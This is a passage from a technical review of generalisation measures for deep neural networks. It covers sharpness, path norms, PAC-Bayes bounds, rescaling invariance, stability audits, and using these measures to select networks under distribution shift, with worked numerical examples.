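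Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, tested a related classical formula on more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures and four datasets. If we treat directions in weight space separately, Takeuchi's correction for the generalisation gap divides the variance of the gradient in each direction by the curvature there and sums the results. For example, if a network has gradient variances of 2 and 1 in two directions, with curvatures of 4 and 0.5, the correction is 2 ÷ 4 + 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.5. The flat direction contributes four times as much as the sharp one, whereas a pure sharpness measure would give the sharp direction more weight.

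The exact formula needs a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which would take nearly 200 terabytes of memory even for ResNet-8, a small network. Naganuma and colleagues therefore used approximations, which let them include networks of up to 134 million weights. The simplest approximation divides the total variance by the total curvature, and it can rank networks differently from the exact formula. For the network above, it gives 3 ÷ 4.5 = 0.67. A second network with variances of 1.5 and 0.5 and curvatures of 1 and 1 has a smaller correction, 2.0, but a larger ratio, 1.0.

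Takeuchi's correction tracked the gap well only near the neural tangent kernel regime, where a network is so wide that its weights barely move during training and its output is almost a linear function of them. In this regime, the training loss has a single best solution near the starting point, as the classical derivation requires. Outside this regime, the network's internal features change as it learns, and many settings of the weights compute the same function, for example when two hidden units swap places. Naganuma and colleagues show in theory and in experiments that the correlation disappears there.

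A user still has to work out whether a given network falls within this scope. Naganuma and colleagues use the number of weights per training example as a rough guide, and observed stronger correlations when it was large and when networks had shortcut connections. They acknowledge that this number alone is not enough, because the learning rate, the starting weights and the architecture also matter. Measuring how far the network departs from its linear approximation during training would be a more direct check, which they leave for future work. Unlike calibration, this check needs no labelled test images, so it could become a condition that users can check in practice.

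### Why no measure can work everywhere

Every measure so far has failed somewhere. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove that a large class of bounds cannot be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error for every training method and every distribution of data. Their results apply to overparameterised networks, which could fit the training set in many different ways.

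The first result covers every estimate that depends only on the trained network and its training data. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of examples that the networks could label in every possible way. If the training set has at most d/2 examples, the estimate is wrong by about 12.5 percentage points or more for at least 49% of the combinations of training method and data distribution.

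A small example shows where such an error comes from. Suppose there are only 100 pictures in the world, each of a cat or a dog, and a network that could label them in any way trains on 50 of them and gets those 50 right. If the training method happens to suit the problem, the network also labels the other 50 correctly, and its error over all 100 pictures is 0%. If it doesn't, the network gets about half of the other 50 wrong, and its error is about 25%. The network and the 50 training pictures can be identical in both cases, so any estimate based only on them must be the same. The best compromise is an estimate of 12.5%, which is off by about 12.5 points in both cases.

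The second result allows the estimate to depend on the training method as well. This helps with some methods. For example, if a method ignores the data and always returns the same network, the training error is an excellent estimate of the error on new data. But if a method learns a sufficiently rich family of problems well, no estimate can be accurate for every distribution. One such family is parity problems, where the label depends on whether an odd or even number of chosen input bits are 1. For a method that learns a suitable part of this family, every estimate is sometimes off by at least 25 percentage points. In a related family with 11 classes, the error in the estimate can reach at least 45 points. The result also covers measures taken from the training run, such as gradient noise, because the method and the data determine the run.

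Researchers disagree about how many published bounds the first result covers. Gastpar and colleagues think it covers bounds based on spectral norms, the path norm and sharpness when applied to large networks, but accept that other views have merit. The results don't apply to errors counted on a validation set, though Gastpar and colleagues consider this a measurement that gives little insight into why a method generalises. They recommend that theorists develop bounds for specific combinations of training method and data.

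Most of the tests in the earlier sections check only whether a measure ranks networks correctly, which a loose bound can do. But the example also applies to rankings. Suppose two networks both get the 50 training pictures right and disagree on the others. Whichever network is right about the others should rank higher. A measure that uses only the networks and the training pictures gives the same two values whichever network is right, so it must rank them wrongly in at least one of the two cases.

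A measure may still succeed on photographs. Natural images are a tiny part of all the distributions that the proofs cover, and few people train networks on parity problems. But a measure that ranks networks correctly must succeed because of some regularity in the data or the training method, and only experiments can show how far that regularity extends. The test has to vary both the data and the training method, and the stated scope should name both. The 2020 collection had only two sets of small photographs, so even a perfect score on it would have been weak evidence about other kinds of data.

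## Measures that move while test error does not

The tests so far check whether a measure changes when the generalisation gap changes. A good measure should also stay the same when the gap stays the same, but ranking scores hardly test this. The noise filter of Dziugaite and colleagues discards pairs of networks with nearly equal gaps, and τ only scores whether the measure ranks such a pair correctly, though the order of the two gaps is often due to chance. One can test for stability directly by changing something that leaves a network's predictions, or at least its test error, unchanged and seeing how much the measure changes.

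### Rescaling the weights

The cleanest way to change a measure without changing test error is the ReLU rescaling from the first section, which needs no training. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction the same. In a two-layer network where each layer's squared weights sum to 9, this raises the sum over both layers from 18 to 900.09. The path norm doesn't change, because every path from input to output uses one weight from each layer, so the factors of 10 cancel.

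*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that most definitions of sharpness fail this test. A tiny network illustrates the problem. It multiplies its input by w₁, applies a ReLU and multiplies the result by w₂. Its one training example has input 1 and target 1, and its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights 1 and 1 fit the example perfectly, and so do 10 and 0.1. At any such solution, the curvature of the loss in its sharpest direction is w₁² + w₂². This curvature, written λmax, is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

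| Weights | λmax | Largest rise in loss if each weight may change by 0.1 | Largest rise in loss if each weight may change by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 100.01 | 0.52 | 0.022 |

Dinh and colleagues proved that the same trick works for any ReLU network with one hidden layer, as long as the loss has some curvature at the solution. There are then weights that compute the same function and have an arbitrarily large λmax. An older definition measures flatness as the volume of the connected region around a solution where the loss stays nearly constant. This volume is infinite for every solution, because each one belongs to an endless family of equivalent weights, so all solutions count as equally flat.

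The last column of the table shows one remedy, the adaptive sharpness that *ASAM* (2021) introduced, described in the previous section. It lets each weight move in proportion to its size, so a weight of 10 may move by 1 and a weight of 0.1 by 0.01. Their product is then 11 × 0.11, the same as the 1.1 × 1.1 for two weights of 1. Rescaling can still change the magnitude-scaled sharpness of the 2019 study, because the fixed allowance in its limits matters once a layer's weights are very small.

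In *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020) proposed another definition of flatness that is unaffected by rescaling. It is roughly the curvature in one layer multiplied by the squared size of that layer's weights. For the second weight in the example, this gives w₁² × w₂², which is 1 in both rows. They report that relative flatness correlates strongly with generalisation.

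Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, call the rescaled networks artificial because ordinary training never produces such lopsided networks. They point out that λmax might still be a useful predictor among networks that people actually train. Failing the rescaling test rules out λmax as the cause of a small gap, but not as a predictor. Passing the test is also weak evidence, since parameter count passes it, and so does adaptive sharpness, which Andriushchenko and colleagues found to be a poor guide to test error in modern networks.

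### Changing the optimiser or the learning rate

Zhang and Louis looked for the same weakness in ordinary training. They changed one setting at a time, chose changes that barely affect test error, and plotted the measure next to the error. Their main example is a ResNet-50 trained on 100 to 50,000 clothing images from FashionMNIST.

With momentum SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was close to 0.1 and went up and down. With Adam at 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by a factor of about 10,000. Test error followed much the same curve in all three cases. Using the path norm to explain why more data helps would therefore lead to a different conclusion for each combination of optimiser and learning rate.

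The trend can also reverse. Zhang and Louis trained on 10,000 images and randomised a growing share of the labels, which makes the problem harder and should raise any good measure. With momentum SGD, the path norm fell as they corrupted more labels at a learning rate of 0.001, but rose at a rate a hundred times higher, 0.1. With Adam, a tenfold change in the learning rate was enough to reverse the trend.

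One possible explanation comes from linear regression with more coefficients than examples, where many solutions fit the data. Suppose training picks the solution with the smallest p-norm (the sum of |w|ᵖ over the coefficients, raised to the power 1/p), and we measure that solution's r-norm. For p between 1 and 2, the r-norm keeps changing in one direction as the number of examples grows if r is below 2(p − 1), and levels off if r is above it. The sum of absolute coefficients is the 1-norm, so its dividing line is p = 1.5. It levels off if training minimises the 1.2-norm but keeps changing if training minimises the 2-norm. The optimiser and learning rate may similarly affect which solution a deep network reaches, although nobody has shown this for a ResNet-50.

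Other measures also changed with the optimiser and learning rate. For a DenseNet-121 image network trained on FashionMNIST, the distance from the starting weights fell and then rose under Adam as the training set grew, but fell almost steadily under momentum SGD. Raising Adam's learning rate reversed the order of two PAC-Bayes measures for large training sets, with no matching change in accuracy.

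### Drift after the network has fitted its data

Zhang and Louis also followed the measures during training. Once training accuracy reaches 100% and test error settles, a good measure should settle too. With momentum SGD, the ResNet-50 fitted its training data after about 27 epochs, and the path norm then declined slowly from around 500. With Adam at the same learning rate, fitting took about 114 epochs, and the path norm, which was about 0.01 early in training, kept climbing afterwards to about 1. The PAC-Bayes measures and the distance from the starting weights also kept growing under Adam but stayed almost flat under SGD. The inverse margin settled under both.

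Cross-entropy probably causes much of this drift, because it keeps falling as the output scores grow, even after the network classifies every training example correctly. Adam seems to increase the scores more than SGD does. Training to a fixed loss, as in the 2019 and 2020 studies, should limit the drift by limiting how far the scores can grow. The drift is therefore a bigger problem when training runs for a fixed number of epochs.

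### Data that a measure cannot tell apart

A stable measure is useful only if it still responds to changes that affect test error. The PAC-Bayes measure based on the size of the weights changed less with the training recipe than the path norm did, and it is one of the better measures in earlier comparisons. But when Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the measure gave nearly the same curve for all three, even though the test errors were clearly different and fell fastest with more data on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10.

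Another experiment scrambled the pixels of MNIST images so that no usable pattern remained. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on 10,000 images, using the checkpoint with the best cross-entropy.

| Images and optimiser | Test error | Path norm | PAC-Bayes measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, momentum SGD | 2.2% | 2,980 | 15.4 |
| Ordinary, Adam | 1.6% | 0.173 | 4.5 |
| Scrambled, momentum SGD | 46.0% | 117 | 13.8 |
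| Scrambled, Adam | 43.7% | 0.081 | 4.2 |

Switching the optimiser changed the path norm by a factor of about 17,000 and the test error by 0.6 points. Scrambling the images raised the test error by more than 40 points, while both measures fell. A study that trained all its networks on ordinary MNIST images would have missed the second failure.

As a reference, Zhang and Louis use a bound that depends on the architecture and the training data but not on the trained weights. Its main ingredient is P, the probability that a network with random weights labels the whole training set correctly:

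−ln(1 − error) < [ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of training examples, and δ and γ are small chances of failure. If n is 10,000, P is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and δ and γ are both 0.01, the right-hand side is (1,000 + 9.2 + 4.6 + 4.6) ÷ 9,999, or about 0.102, so the error is below 9.7%. Harder data make P smaller and the bound larger. For the ResNet-50, the bound was 10.1% on the ordinary MNIST images and 50.4% on the scrambled ones. The bound also ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order. Nobody can compute P directly for a large network, so Zhang and Louis estimate it from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes infinitely wide networks of the same architecture.

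### A schedule that inflates the weights

A network trained with Adam and one trained with SGD can have the same test error but make different mistakes, so the measure might be reacting to a real difference between them. Zhang and Louis therefore also prove a result for networks with normalisation layers, where the two networks compared compute exactly the same function. Doubling the weights before a normalisation layer changes no prediction but halves the gradient. To keep the training path equivalent, each update must be twice as large, so the learning rate must be four times as high.

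The weights can therefore grow a little at every step without affecting what the network learns. If the learning rate rises exponentially and the weight decay is adjusted to match, the network computes the same function at every step as it would with both held fixed. If the weights grow by an extra 0.05% per step, then after 10,000 steps they are about 150 times as large as they would be with fixed settings, and the learning rate is about 22,000 times as high.

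Zhang and Louis tested this on a fully connected network with normalisation after each hidden layer, trained on MNIST. As they increased the growth rate, test error barely changed, while the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude. With batch normalisation, merging the normalisation layers into the weights before computing the measures should remove nearly all of this increase, so the schedule is also a good check that the code merges them correctly.

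### A score for the spread

To compare many measures, Zhang and Louis introduced the Conditional Measure Spread (CMS). It works as follows:

1. Take all pairs of runs whose test errors differ by at most a tolerance, such as one or two percentage points.
2. For each pair, divide the larger value of the measure by the smaller and take the natural logarithm.
3. Report the median of these logarithms.

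Suppose three runs have test errors of 10.0%, 10.3% and 10.6%, and their values on the measure are 100, 150 and 800. All three pairs of runs are within one percentage point of test error. Their log ratios are ln(150/100) = 0.41, ln(800/150) = 1.67 and ln(800/100) = 2.08, so the score is the median, 1.67. Two runs with practically the same test error therefore typically differ by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, on the measure. A score of 0 would mean that such runs typically have the same value.

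The second score, Excess CMS, is meant to isolate the spread that comes from hyperparameters by removing the variation between seeds. It is often larger than the plain score, probably because the plain score includes pairs of runs that differ only in seed, whose similar values pull the median down. If the first two runs in the example had the same hyperparameters, leaving out their pair would raise the median from 1.67 to 1.88.

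Zhang and Louis computed both scores for three architectures (DenseNet-121, Network-in-Network and ResNet-50) on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. The table gives the median over these six combinations, with a tolerance of two points.

| Measure | CMS | Excess CMS | Typical factor between runs (from CMS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes, magnitude-scaled | 0.094 | 0.095 | 1.1 |
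| Inverse margin | 0.227 | 0.204 | 1.3 |
| Sharpness, random noise | 0.486 | 0.535 | 1.6 |
| PAC-Bayes, size of weights | 0.557 | 0.697 | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 1.158 | 1.182 | 3.2 |
| Distance from the starting weights | 1.537 | 1.666 | 4.7 |
| Product of spectral norms | 67.3 | 72.7 | About 10²⁹ |

With a tolerance of one point, these measures keep the same order and most score slightly lower. For example, the PAC-Bayes measure based on the size of the weights scores 0.516 and the path norm scores 1.073. The architecture affects the scores more than the tolerance does. With the two-point tolerance, the path norm scored 0.349 for Network-in-Network on CIFAR-10 and 2.116 for ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST. The large 2019 and 2020 studies used variants of Network-in-Network, so they probably made the path norm look steadier than it is on deeper networks.

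Taking the square root of a measure halves its CMS, even though the ranking of the networks stays the same. The product of spectral norms has such an extreme CMS largely because it multiplies over layers. If the norm of each of 100 layers doubles, the product grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A fairer comparison divides the CMS by the same median computed over pairs of networks whose test errors clearly differ, say by more than five points. Taking a square root halves both medians, so the ratio doesn't change. Suppose the second median is 1.8 in the three-run example. The ratio is then 1.67 ÷ 1.8, or 0.93, so the measure varies almost as much between equally good networks as between good and bad ones.

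### Objections to the audit

One of three objections that Zhang and Louis discuss is that optimisers affect which solution a network finds, and therefore how well it generalises, so a measure that reacts to the optimiser may be picking up a real signal. They agree that a measure should respond when the learned function changes, but criticise measures that change a lot while predictions and test error stay essentially the same. They recommend comparing optimisers at matched points, such as the first epoch with 100% training accuracy. This reply is strongest for the inflated weights, where the function is identical, and weaker for the learning curves, because those runs had no early stopping and only their test errors were similar.

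The second objection is that better definitions may fix the problem, for example by scaling sharpness to the size of the weights or by using the whole distribution of margins. Zhang and Louis reply that they tested such versions and still found reversals. But their own scores partly support the objection. Scaling the noise to the size of the weights cut the spread of the PAC-Bayes measure from 0.557 to 0.094, and a typical difference of 10% between equally good networks seems tolerable. The spread score can't show whether the scaled version still distinguishes easy data from hard data.

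The third objection is that the reference bound assumes an infinitely wide network, which doesn't learn new internal features as real networks do, and ignores data augmentation and the optimiser. Its stability may come from leaving out things that matter. Zhang and Louis accept this and describe the bound as a calibration tool. If it stops tracking test error in a setting where features matter, and a measure of the trained network still tracks it, they would count that as evidence for the measure. The bound also can't help anyone choose between two learning rates, since it gives both the same value.

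Zhang and Louis want every paper that proposes a measure to report how it responds to the learning rate and optimiser, whether it ranks datasets by difficulty, and whether it keeps changing after the training error reaches zero. These checks require training far fewer networks than a full grid, so they are worth running first. Zhang and Louis also stress that stability is necessary but not sufficient. Parameter count, for example, has a perfect stability score of 0 but is not a good predictor of test error.

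### Pushing the measure down during training

Another test is to force the measure down and see whether test error also falls. Jiang and colleagues warned that this experiment is hard to interpret if training fails to lower the measure or was already keeping it low. Kaur and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by lowering λmax in several ways and checking each time that it had fallen.

The simplest way to change λmax without changing test error is to change the learning rate. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½hw², where h is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If h is larger than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. Gradient descent on the full training set therefore can't settle where the largest curvature, λmax, is well above 2/η, which is 400 for a learning rate of 0.005 and 40 for 0.05. In practice,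 λmax usually hovers just above this limit. The learning rate thus largely determines λmax, whether or not the network generalises well.

Kaur and colleagues trained a VGG-11, a plain convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 100 or 5,000 images, and stopped each run at 99% training accuracy. They also used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which is designed to find flat solutions. At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. A larger ρ penalises sharpness more strongly. To study dropout, they trained a small fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST.

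| Change | λmax | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batch of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, batch of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Learning rate and batch size raised in proportion | Falls | About the same |
| Stronger SAM, batch of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Stronger SAM, batch of 5,000 | Falls | Flat or slightly lower |
| Stronger SAM, batch of 5,000, with batch normalisation | Falls | Rises |
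| Dropout raised to 0.2 | Falls | Rises slightly |
| Dropout of 0.7 instead of 0.1 | Falls | Falls |
| Batch normalisation added, high learning rate | About the same | Rises |
| Batch normalisation added, low learning rate | About the same or slightly lower | Falls |

The third row is the clearest counterexample to the idea that flatness predicts generalisation. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.025 and the batch size from 100 to 500 keeps their ratio fixed, and networks with the same ratio reached similar accuracy with different λmax. Small-batch and large-batch networks with similar λmax also differed clearly in accuracy. This suggests that a lower λmax is not enough to improve generalisation, and that how it is lowered matters. A study limited to small batches would probably have missed this, because the rows with a batch of 100 look like good evidence for flatness.

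Kaur and colleagues say their findings may not hold for other definitions of flatness, such as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. λmax was already a weak candidate because it fails the rescaling test. The result for SAM with large batches and batch normalisation comes from a single seed. Each change in these experiments also affects more than λmax, so some could have improved flatness while harming something else. However, *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) had similarly found that a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 with regularisation tended to have a larger λmax and to generalise better.

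Later theory has made the link between SAM and flatness less certain. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) studies convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped and ordinary gradient descent is known to generalise optimally. It proves that a sharpness-aware form of gradient descent reaches a flat minimum, but that this minimum sometimes generalises strictly worse than the solution of ordinary gradient descent. SAM itself may end at a minimum that isn't flat, and may also generalise worse. These are constructed cases, so they show that flatness doesn't guarantee good generalisation, but they don't show that it usually fails to help.

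Experiments on neural networks are more favourable to flatness. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) found that SAM and small batches both reach minima with a larger volume and modestly improve test accuracy, but that larger volume didn't explain the improvement from more training data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found cases where sharper networks generalised better. Flatness may therefore help to compare optimisers on one dataset but be misleading when the data or regularisation changes.

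Rescaling matters even more when a measure becomes part of the training objective. In the two-weight example, a penalty on λmax could lower it from 100.01 to 2 by changing the weights from 10 and 0.1 to 1 and 1, without changing a single prediction. Accuracy would not improve, and we would learn nothing about flatness. Rescaling can't lower a measure that is invariant to it. *ASAM* trains on one such measure, adaptive sharpness, by taking larger uphill steps for larger weights, and *FAM* (2023) adds another, relative flatness, to the training objective. Since relative flatness needs only one layer, it takes much less computation than a measure based on the Hessian of the whole network.

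Anyone running such an experiment should record the measure, the training loss and the test error for several penalty strengths and seeds. They should also lower the measure in at least two unrelated ways. With SAM, a useful control is to replace the uphill step with a random step of the same length. If the random step improves accuracy just as much, the gain probably comes from adding noise to the weights rather than avoiding the sharpest directions.

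## Using a measure to choose a network or predict its error

A measure that fails to explain generalisation may still help someone choose which of several trained networks to deploy, or estimate a network's test error. But a good rank correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice, because the user deploys only the network that the measure ranks best. Mistakes lower in the ranking don't affect this choice, but a mistake at the top can lead the user to deploy a network with a much higher test error than the best one available.

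### Regret

Suppose four networks have the test errors below, and someone chooses the network with the lowest value of a measure:

| Network | Test error | Measure X | Measure Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 14% | 1 | 4 |
| C | 15% | 3 | 3 |
| D | 20% | 4 | 2 |

Measure X orders five of the six pairs of networks correctly, so its Kendall's τ is 0.67. But it puts the best network, A, behind the second best, B, so a user who picks the network with the lowest value gets B. Measure Y has a τ of 0, but its lowest value belongs to A.

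Regret is the error of the chosen network minus the error of the best one available, which is 4 points for X and 0 for Y. Normalised regret divides this by the distance between the best and the worst network:

normalised regret = (chosen − best) ÷ (worst − best)

X has a normalised regret of (14 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.4. A random choice has an average regret of (0 + 4 + 5 + 10) ÷ 4 = 4.75 points, or 0.475 after normalising. Choosing by X is therefore only slightly better than choosing at random, despite its high τ.

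Normalising lets a study average over collections with very different errors, but it also makes the score depend on the worst network. If a fifth network failed to train and has an error of 90%, the regret of X is still 4 points, but its normalised regret drops to 4 ÷ 80 = 0.05. The normalised regret of a random choice also drops, to 0.25. A study should therefore report regret in points as well, and always show the score of a random choice on the same networks.

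### What a selector may use

A selector is any rule that returns one network from a list, such as "take the lowest sharpness" or "take the highest validation accuracy". Selectors differ in the information they need:

| Information | Examples of selectors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters only | Rules of thumb, parameter count | None, even before training |
| Final weights | Weight norms, predictors learned from weights | Access to the weights |
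| Training data as well | Margins, sharpness, training loss | Computation |
| Training run | Distance from the starting weights, early gradient noise | Saving more during training |
| Validation labels | Validation accuracy | Labelled examples lost to training |
| Unlabelled test inputs | Disagreement between two networks trained with different seeds | Having the inputs in advance |

Dziugaite and colleagues suggest that if two measures are about equally precise, we may prefer the one that needs less information, because it is more general. For selection, it matters more that if a measure beats its rivals only because it uses more information, this isn't evidence that it is a better measure.

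Validation accuracy is the most important baseline to compare a measure against. With 10,000 validation images and an error of 12%, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. It rises to about 1 point with 1,000 images and 2.3 points with 200. A measure can therefore improve very little on validation accuracy when labels are plentiful and the deployment data resemble the training data. It is more likely to do better when labels are scarce.

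Comparing a measure with validation accuracy on the same networks is slightly unfair to the measure, because someone who relies on it could also have trained on the validation images. A fairer test would give two users the same 50,000 labelled images. One would train on 40,000 and choose a network by its accuracy on the remaining 10,000, while the other would train on all 50,000 and choose by the measure. Letting the first user retrain the chosen setup on all 50,000 would make the test stricter for the measure.

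Validation accuracy also loses its main advantage when the deployment data differ from the training data, because it then estimates the error on the wrong kind of data. Generalisation measures are most promising in this situation.

### A benchmark on altered images

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID*, a benchmark first published in February and revised in August. They trained a plain three-layer convolutional network, ResNetV2-32 and Network-in-Network on CIFAR-10, varying the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay. For Network-in-Network they also varied depth and width. The August version covers 12,975 finished runs and 40 measures.

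They tested every network on ordinary, corrupted and perturbed CIFAR-10 images. To perturb an image, they turned it into a short sequence of altered frames. The main comparisons on perturbed images use 31 frames with Gaussian noise. The gap on altered images is training accuracy minus accuracy on those images.

The August version scores the measures in three stages: Ψ as a first screening, then the sign-error, then normalised regret. This table shows Ψ for some of the measures, averaged over the three architectures:

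| Measure | Clean images | Corrupted images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-scaled sharpness | 0.153 | 0.208 | 0.292 |
| Basic sharpness | 0.125 | 0.190 | 0.292 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.032 | 0.175 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error | −0.022 | 0.135 | 0.193 |
| Training loss | −0.096 | 0.077 | 0.131 |
| Path norm (sum of log layer norms) | 0.138 | −0.017 | −0.058 |

The input-gradient norm measures how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in the image. It was useless for predicting the gap on clean images but among the better measures on altered ones. This makes sense because a network that is sensitive to small changes should suffer more from noise. The path norm predicted the gap better on clean images than on altered ones. A researcher who kept only the measures that worked on clean images would therefore have kept the path norm and discarded the input-gradient norm.

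Sharpness did reasonably well on all three kinds of image, but part of its success on altered images comes from predicting errors on clean ones. When Nakai and colleagues instead tested how well the measures predict the drop in accuracy from clean test images to corrupted ones, the Ψ of magnitude-scaled sharpness fell from 0.208 to 0.090, while that of the input-gradient norm fell only from 0.175 to 0.150.

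The averages also hide large differences between architectures. The family of calibration measures had a Ψ of 0.355 on corrupted images for Network-in-Network, but 0.092 for ResNetV2-32 and 0.044 for the three-layer network.

Changes in learning rate are much harder to rank than changes in weight decay, as the sign-errors for Network-in-Network showed earlier. This is a problem for users, who often tune the learning rate first. Norm, margin and sharpness measures were best at ranking changes in weight decay on clean images, while optimisation, calibration and information-criterion measures (such as Takeuchi's correction) were best on corrupted ones.

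The February version also covered natural differences between datasets, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on images from several sources. Sharpness and optimisation measures were again the strongest predictors of the gap on an unseen source, but their correlations with it had the opposite sign. Choosing the flattest network, as the CIFAR-10 results suggested, would therefore have tended to select one with a larger gap.

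### Choosing one network

In the selection stage, each candidate set contains all runs from one sweep of one architecture, scored on either corrupted or perturbed images. The 13 collections of runs and two kinds of altered image give 26 candidate sets. Each selector picks one run per set without any information about the altered images. The first three columns of the next table include only the 9,682 runs with a training loss of at most 0.01, and the last column includes all runs.

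| Selector | Normalised regret (95% interval) | Choice in the best fifth | Regret without the loss filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-scaled sharpness | 0.132 (0.084–0.188) | 58% | 0.071 |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 (0.088–0.189) | 65% | 0.144 |
| Basic sharpness | 0.144 (0.097–0.196) | 62% | 0.243 |
| Validation accuracy | 0.178 (0.111–0.255) | 58% | 0.300 |
| Training loss | 0.195 (0.122–0.275) | 50% | 0.292 |
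| Calibration error | 0.206 (0.138–0.283) | 42% | 0.286 |
| Random choice | 0.394 (0.360–0.426) | 20% | 0.478 |
| Validation loss | 0.435 (0.302–0.573) | 23% | 0.370 |

The winning measure adds random noise to the weights, in proportion to their spread in each layer, and records the largest rise in loss over several draws. It multiplies that rise by the average distance the weights have moved from their starting values.

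Several measures were clearly better than a random choice, but it is much less clear that any was better than validation accuracy. The best measure beat validation accuracy by 0.046, which amounts to 0.9 points if the best and worst networks in a set are 20 points apart. The intervals overlap widely, and they are probably too narrow, because the same 13 collections appear twice, once for each kind of altered image. The lead is also partly luck, because the best measure was picked from 40 and compared with a single alternative. However, intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference. A better test is to compute the difference in regret on each candidate set and resample those differences, as Nakai and colleagues do when they compare families of measures.

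Validation loss did slightly worse than a random choice, although it is computed on the same images as validation accuracy. Loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, so a network with fewer mistakes can have a higher loss if it is more confident about them. If validation loss had been the only baseline, nearly every measure would have looked impressive.

High rank agreement didn't ensure a good choice here either. Adaptive sharpness had the highest plain τ of all 40 measures on both kinds of altered image (0.35 and 0.50), but came 22nd in selection, with a regret of 0.243. The loss filter explains part of this regret, which was 0.153 without the filter.

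### The filter and the target

Nakai and colleagues had not fixed the loss filter's threshold in advance. Removing the filter increases the lead of magnitude-scaled sharpness over validation accuracy from 0.046 to 0.229 and reduces the regret of the path norm from 0.435 to 0.153.

The main reason is probably that the selectors had to find the network with the smallest gap, not the most accurate one. A network that labels every image a frog has 10% accuracy on both the training images and the corrupted ones, so its gap is zero and choosing it would count as perfect. Without the filter, a measure can score well by selecting networks that have learned very little. The winning measure may do this, since it is small for a network whose weights have barely moved. Selecting by validation accuracy would avoid such a network and score badly as a result.

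The filter largely removes this problem. When a network misclassifies an example, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that example is at least ln 2, or 0.69. If the average loss is at most 0.01, the network can misclassify at most 0.01 ÷ 0.69 = 1.4% of the training examples. Among the filtered runs, the gap therefore differs from the error on altered images by at most 1.4 points, and the network with the smallest gap is usually also one of the most accurate. This makes the filtered results more useful for choosing a network, even though the threshold came later. A future study should still score the error itself, as Nakai and colleagues recommend.

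The measures also help more on some architectures than on others. On ResNetV2-32, the best family of measures had an average regret of 0.307, compared with 0.364 for a random choice. The best families had an average regret of 0.173 on the three-layer network and 0.136 on Network-in-Network. Nakai and colleagues also compared corrupted images at five levels of severity. None of the five best selectors at the mildest level were among the five best at the next level, although these sets are very small.

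Nakai and colleagues tested whether a measure can be chosen by its record on a related problem that has labels. Using 10 candidate sets, they chose a measure by how it did on corrupted images in nine sets and then used it on perturbed images in the tenth. Its regret was 0.196, almost the same as the 0.197 from always choosing the network with the lowest training loss. Choosing the measure by its record on perturbed images in the other nine sets was no better, with a regret of 0.211. Ten sets are probably too few to show which measure to trust. Both alterations were also Gaussian noise, so this was an easy version of the problem.

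### Combining a measure with validation accuracy

A user with validation labels can combine them with a measure. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, did this to choose among checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training. They trained on images from several sources, such as photographs and paintings, and tested on a source the network had not seen. They saved 51 checkpoints in each of 540 runs.

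Their rule keeps the checkpoints within half a point of the best validation accuracy, then picks the one whose probabilities are most reliable, judged by validation loss and calibration error. They chose the half-point tolerance on one dataset and tested the rule on 360 runs from two others. Compared with choosing by validation accuracy alone, the rule improved calibration and loss on the unseen source. Average accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.50, so there is no clear gain. The rule lowered accuracy by at least one point in 76 of all 540 runs.

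The first step is essential. When Liu and colleagues chose by calibration error alone on OfficeHome, a set of images of everyday objects, they got the checkpoint from before training in 94.4% of runs, and its average accuracy on the unseen source was 2.55%. An untrained network is well calibrated because it spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes, so its low confidence matches its low accuracy. A sensible measure can therefore still select a useless network if one of the candidates scores well on it for a trivial reason.

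Liu and colleagues also prove that no selector without data from the new source can always find the most accurate checkpoint. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier example of two networks that disagree about unseen pictures, and the result applies to validation accuracy as well as to any generalisation measure.

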